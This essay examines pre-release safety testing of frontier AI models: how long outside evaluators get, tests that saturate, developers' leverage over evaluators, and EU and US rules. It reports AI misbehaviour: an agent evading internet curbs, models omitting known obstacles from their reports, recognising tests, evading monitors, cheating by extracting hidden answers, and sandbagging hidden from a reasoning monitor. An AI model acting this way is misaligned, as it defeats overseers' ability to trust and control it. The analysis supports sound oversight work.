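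On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, less than a month after it had restarted its largest run under stricter rules. Bloomberg reported in November that training had only recently resumed, this time with the models cut off from the internet.

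GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The delay doesn't seem to have produced a clearly safer model than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors.

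Staff can keep using a model while its release is held back. On 30 November, Anthropic went further by announcing a delay to training. Some of the coverage confused the two. CNN's account, published as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, states that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of the next one. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the quoted passages concern pre-training, the first long training run. Anthropic moved its start by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a training delay. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

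Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's behaviour, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. He also called for laws that would require risk assessments before training or internal use and let regulators block either. Such laws would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety argument.

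Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a more capable successor with little or no human involvement. If a new model had a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on to its successor or weaken the tests meant to find it. The wait gives staff time to look for such faults before the model can influence the next one.

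Two weeks is short compared with the usual period of internal use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so even if a two-week wait had started on the first day, researchers could have used the model to build its successor for the remaining 28. The value of the wait also depends on the testing done during it. At Astra's typical speed, 14 days would allow fewer than eight consecutive runs of UK AISI's Zero Energy test, though evaluators can run copies in parallel. If a test finds a serious fault late in the wait, somebody needs the authority to keep the model out of research after the two weeks end.

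## How much time outside evaluators get, and what the law requires

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is longer than the time most outside evaluators are known to have had with a model before its release. Those evaluators usually have no legal right to access, so the developer decides whether they get it, when and for how long, and often doesn't publish the dates.

### The documented windows

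miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered the dates that developers and evaluators had published by spring 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so some details could be wrong. The evaluators' own reports confirm the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from NPR. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays the Financial Times' report that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

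| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
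| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | UK AISI | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release but spent three weeks on the evaluation. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. Evaluators can also get different amounts of time with the same model. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, while UK AISI had three working days.

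For many evaluations, the length of the testing window isn't public. METR (2026) listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided, but not how long it had access to them. In its section of OpenAI's system card for Astra, UK AISI mentioned only a "limited amount of testing time". A developer that had given evaluators two months would probably want people to know, so the undisclosed windows may well be short, but outsiders can't check.

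### The claim that months became days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for its newest models. Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it also said that the checkpoints it tested (versions saved during training) were nearly identical to the final models.

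The six months cover OpenAI's whole safety effort on GPT-4, not any one outsider's access, so they are a poor baseline. Outside testing then almost stopped. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, found in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* fits this account, with nothing between March 2023 and August 2024. The August report covered GPT-4o, which was already public.

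METR's access periods then grew from six days for o1-preview to two to three weeks for o3 and four weeks for GPT-5. The newspaper's story centred on o3, but its account and METR's could both be true if other testers had less time than METR. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said after GPT-5's release that "increased access" had made a more meaningful evaluation possible (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*).

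Every later window in the table lasts two weeks or less. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The testers' complaint fits 2026 better than the spring of 2025. But the later windows mostly involve other evaluators and another developer, so they don't prove that any one evaluator's time has steadily fallen.

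A company can also expand its own testing while giving outsiders less time. OpenAI described the tests before GPT-5.6's general release as its most extensive evaluation period yet. Less than two months after that release, SecureBio had four working days to test Astra.

Access has also become more complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's full written reasoning and a "railfree" version without the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator with only the ordinary version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability to help with an attack or has only been trained to refuse.

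### What fits into a week, three weeks or more

UK AISI set out how long its own tests take in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before it took its present name in 2025. It plans three levels of testing:

1. Automated tests cover many areas at once. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
2. If the results show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend one to two weeks trying to get more out of the model by hand and looking for new attacks.
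3. If concern remains, experts test the model in depth. They may also compare how well people do a task with and without its help. This takes several weeks.

Worrying results at one level lead to testing at the next, so a model that caused concern at every level would need at least a month. By these estimates, the three working days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 weren't enough even for the first level with its usual checks, though the institute may have become faster since the estimates were made.

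Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, which often reveal only obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build software to help the model with a task, or repeat runs that failed. With twenty working days or more, they can do all of this. The extra time reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators can check whether a surprising result was a fluke.

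Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same. A larger team could run more tests at once, but it would still have to see one result before deciding what to try next.

The timetable that METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly two weeks can go:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 7 | OpenAI provides a newer one |
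| 11 | OpenAI confirms that the newer one is final |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected it and recommends repeating the tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | METR publishes its evaluation |

METR collected nearly all its published results after the warning, so it had about two days to produce a first version. It could do this because its tasks were ready and scoring was mostly automatic. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions it couldn't investigate, such as whether training had artificially suppressed any of the abilities it was measuring.

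SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran automated tests, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total questioning two checkpoints of the model. The newer checkpoint outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. But the team didn't systematically try to break the model's safeguards, so it couldn't say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

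SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after the model's limited release on 26 June. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The first customers were trusted organisations, which limited the danger, but an earlier test could have given OpenAI the result before anyone outside the company was using the model.

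Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their overseers, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo would have needed new experiments and expected them to take "a significant amount of time". The likely reason is that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in another passage, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

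If a model recognises a test for deception, its good behaviour in that test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo could have run its existing tests in the time available and reported a clean result. I think it was right not to, though Anthropic then released the model without Apollo's judgement.

### Tests that wear out

Evaluators also need new tests because models saturate the old ones, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, QbitAI reported.

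METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also became unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result varied greatly depending on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
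|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the range in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

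Counting cheating as success had mattered much less seven months earlier, when it raised the estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For Sol, it raised the estimate at least 24-fold. Another month with the same tasks would not have solved this problem, because METR needed longer tasks with fewer loopholes.

Developers' own tests also become less useful over time. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by the time it assessed Opus 4.6. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Those employees knew the work well, but 16 opinions from inside the company are weak evidence for such a decision.

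OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat. It is also replacing two of its three older tests of more advanced biological design. Astra scored 55.8% on one set of 322 virology questions, compared with an average of 22.1% for experts.

A low score may soon be hard to interpret as well. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is evidence only that Astra can hide such mistakes when instructed to, since it didn't hide them when OpenAI merely told it about the monitor.

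Evaluators can't build good replacement tests during a short window. AI Lab Watch estimated that a set of automated evaluations took about 10,000 hours of work. One person works 160 hours in 20 eight-hour days, so building that set in a 20-day window would take more than 60 people working full time. Evaluators have to write such tests before the model arrives, which takes money and staff, and then use the window to adapt them.

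### Who sets the terms

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed that SecureBio would have five working days to assess Astra. SecureBio planned a smaller assessment to fit that time, but received only four days. NPR found this in a disclosure that SecureBio made under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 working days for substantially new systems.

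Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a short testing period may get no access to the model. The developer loses little, because it can release the model anyway.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and said it hadn't changed the reports' conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

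SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments, and it discloses whether the developer paid and how long it had access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models, and it admits that this encourages a "cordial relationship". Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

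Completely separating evaluators from AI developers would be difficult. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer with experience in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the right expertise have usually crossed paths during their careers. Anthropic has brought in staff from the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with access similar to that of employees. This could solve the problem of short testing periods, but Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies.

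Government testers depend on developers too. In September 2025 Anthropic said that UK AISI had worked with its models at several stages of development and that the findings had improved its safeguards. A year later the company released Mythos 5.1, which the institute had not tested.

### What four weeks would cost

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

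Waiting that long puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait too. The best model on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has kept its place for a median of 49 days. A developer that held back a finished model for 28 days while its competitors kept to their schedules would lose 57% of the typical time in the lead. This helps explain why voluntary windows are short even at companies that value outside testing.

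A 28-day window would usually delay release by less than 28 days. SecureBio had Astra for six calendar days, so the window would have added at most 22. Evaluators can also start while the developer is still building safeguards, as they did with GPT-4o. If every company had to wait, the order of release would stay the same. The delays also wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because developers could keep releasing models at the same rate, with each reaching users up to four weeks later.

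Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months (122 days), and a 28-day test would also use up 23% of that time. If evaluators found a dangerous ability on the last day, defenders would still have about 94 days before anyone could download a similar model. They would have somewhat longer if the makers of open models learn from a closed model's outputs, because releasing the closed model later would delay the open ones too.

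One of developers' objections to long windows is that the model may change so much in 20 working days that evaluators test the wrong version. Evaluators could test an early version thoroughly and repeat the most important tests on the final one, as METR did in a hurry with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's own defence in 2025 also weakens the objection, because if its checkpoints are nearly identical to the released models, evaluators can safely start earlier.

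Giving more outsiders longer access also raises the risk of leaks. A leak could reveal a launch date or an embarrassing failure, and evaluators who can see inside a model might learn how its developer built it. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, using accounts that expire, and letting outsiders read the most sensitive documents only on site. These measures take staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support", though AI Lab Watch doubted that just providing API access could be so hard.

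I think the strongest objection is that people lose the benefits of a better model while they wait. At the rate the Glasswing partners found serious software flaws with Mythos Preview, a four-week delay would have postponed the discovery of about 5,000. A developer can avoid much of this loss by giving defenders limited access while evaluators continue their work. This carries some risk, but far less than a general release.

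Not every model needs four weeks. Charnock and colleagues would accept basic access for a small update and reserve the deepest access, including to the model's internal calculations, for a large increase in ability. Someone would have to classify each release in advance, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call its model a small update.

Outside evaluators can also continue their work after release. On 12 March, 35 days after Opus 4.6 came out, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of the report, which let METR examine the company's reasoning as well as the model. A review after release comes too late for models with open weights, because the developer can't recall them.

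### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules, but they took more than five years to become enforceable.

| Date | Stage of the EU AI Act | An OpenAI model in use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on its main terms | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
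| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin | o3 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 |

Under the Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

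The 20 business days come from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this in some other way. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for evaluators and can't find any. They also agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term that is open to interpretation. Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's four weeks of access reached 20 business days, and METR didn't use all of it.

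American state laws mainly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report the results of their risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider had tested the model. Developers must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, which a release-day report would not cover.

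New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published plans, along with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 relies on a later audit, which isn't a condition of release. An auditor can discover that a company broke its promises, and the prospect of being audited may make the company more careful.

| Rule | Outside test before release? | What it relies on |
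|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | The developer's own evaluations, with enforcement by the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | A published plan and a report at release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | A published plan and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not required | A later audit |

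Government testing under the federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Published plans are still useful because customers and officials can hold a company to its promise of outside tests. But none of these laws makes a developer wait for outside evaluators' results before releasing a model. Even the Code's 20 days would be of limited value if a company could release a model right after receiving an alarming report, so a stronger rule would also have to state what happens when evaluators find a problem.

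### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

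The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and the proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. If the Act had passed quickly in its original form, it would have largely missed the systems that people now worry about most.

The second half applies less well to models behind an API. Italy had ChatGPT blocked for its residents four months after launch, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline the day it received the US government's directive. Governments can therefore still act after release if the developer controls the only copy. Both were back within a month, so keeping a popular model off the market may be harder.

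Some of the early ignorance is also avoidable. Collingridge was writing about effects that nobody could yet know, but AI developers often know things about a model that outsiders don't. Evaluators could learn much more with better tests and four weeks instead of four days. But no test can show how hundreds of millions of people will use a product. The surge in sexualised images on X, for example, depended on publicity as well as on what Grok could do.

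The dilemma is worst for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of them on the day most outsiders first see them. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. Applied to AI, his advice would mean giving powerful open-weight models the longest outside tests, while closed models could go to a few customers during testing. Such a rule would need support beyond Europe and the United States, since many of the best open models come from China.
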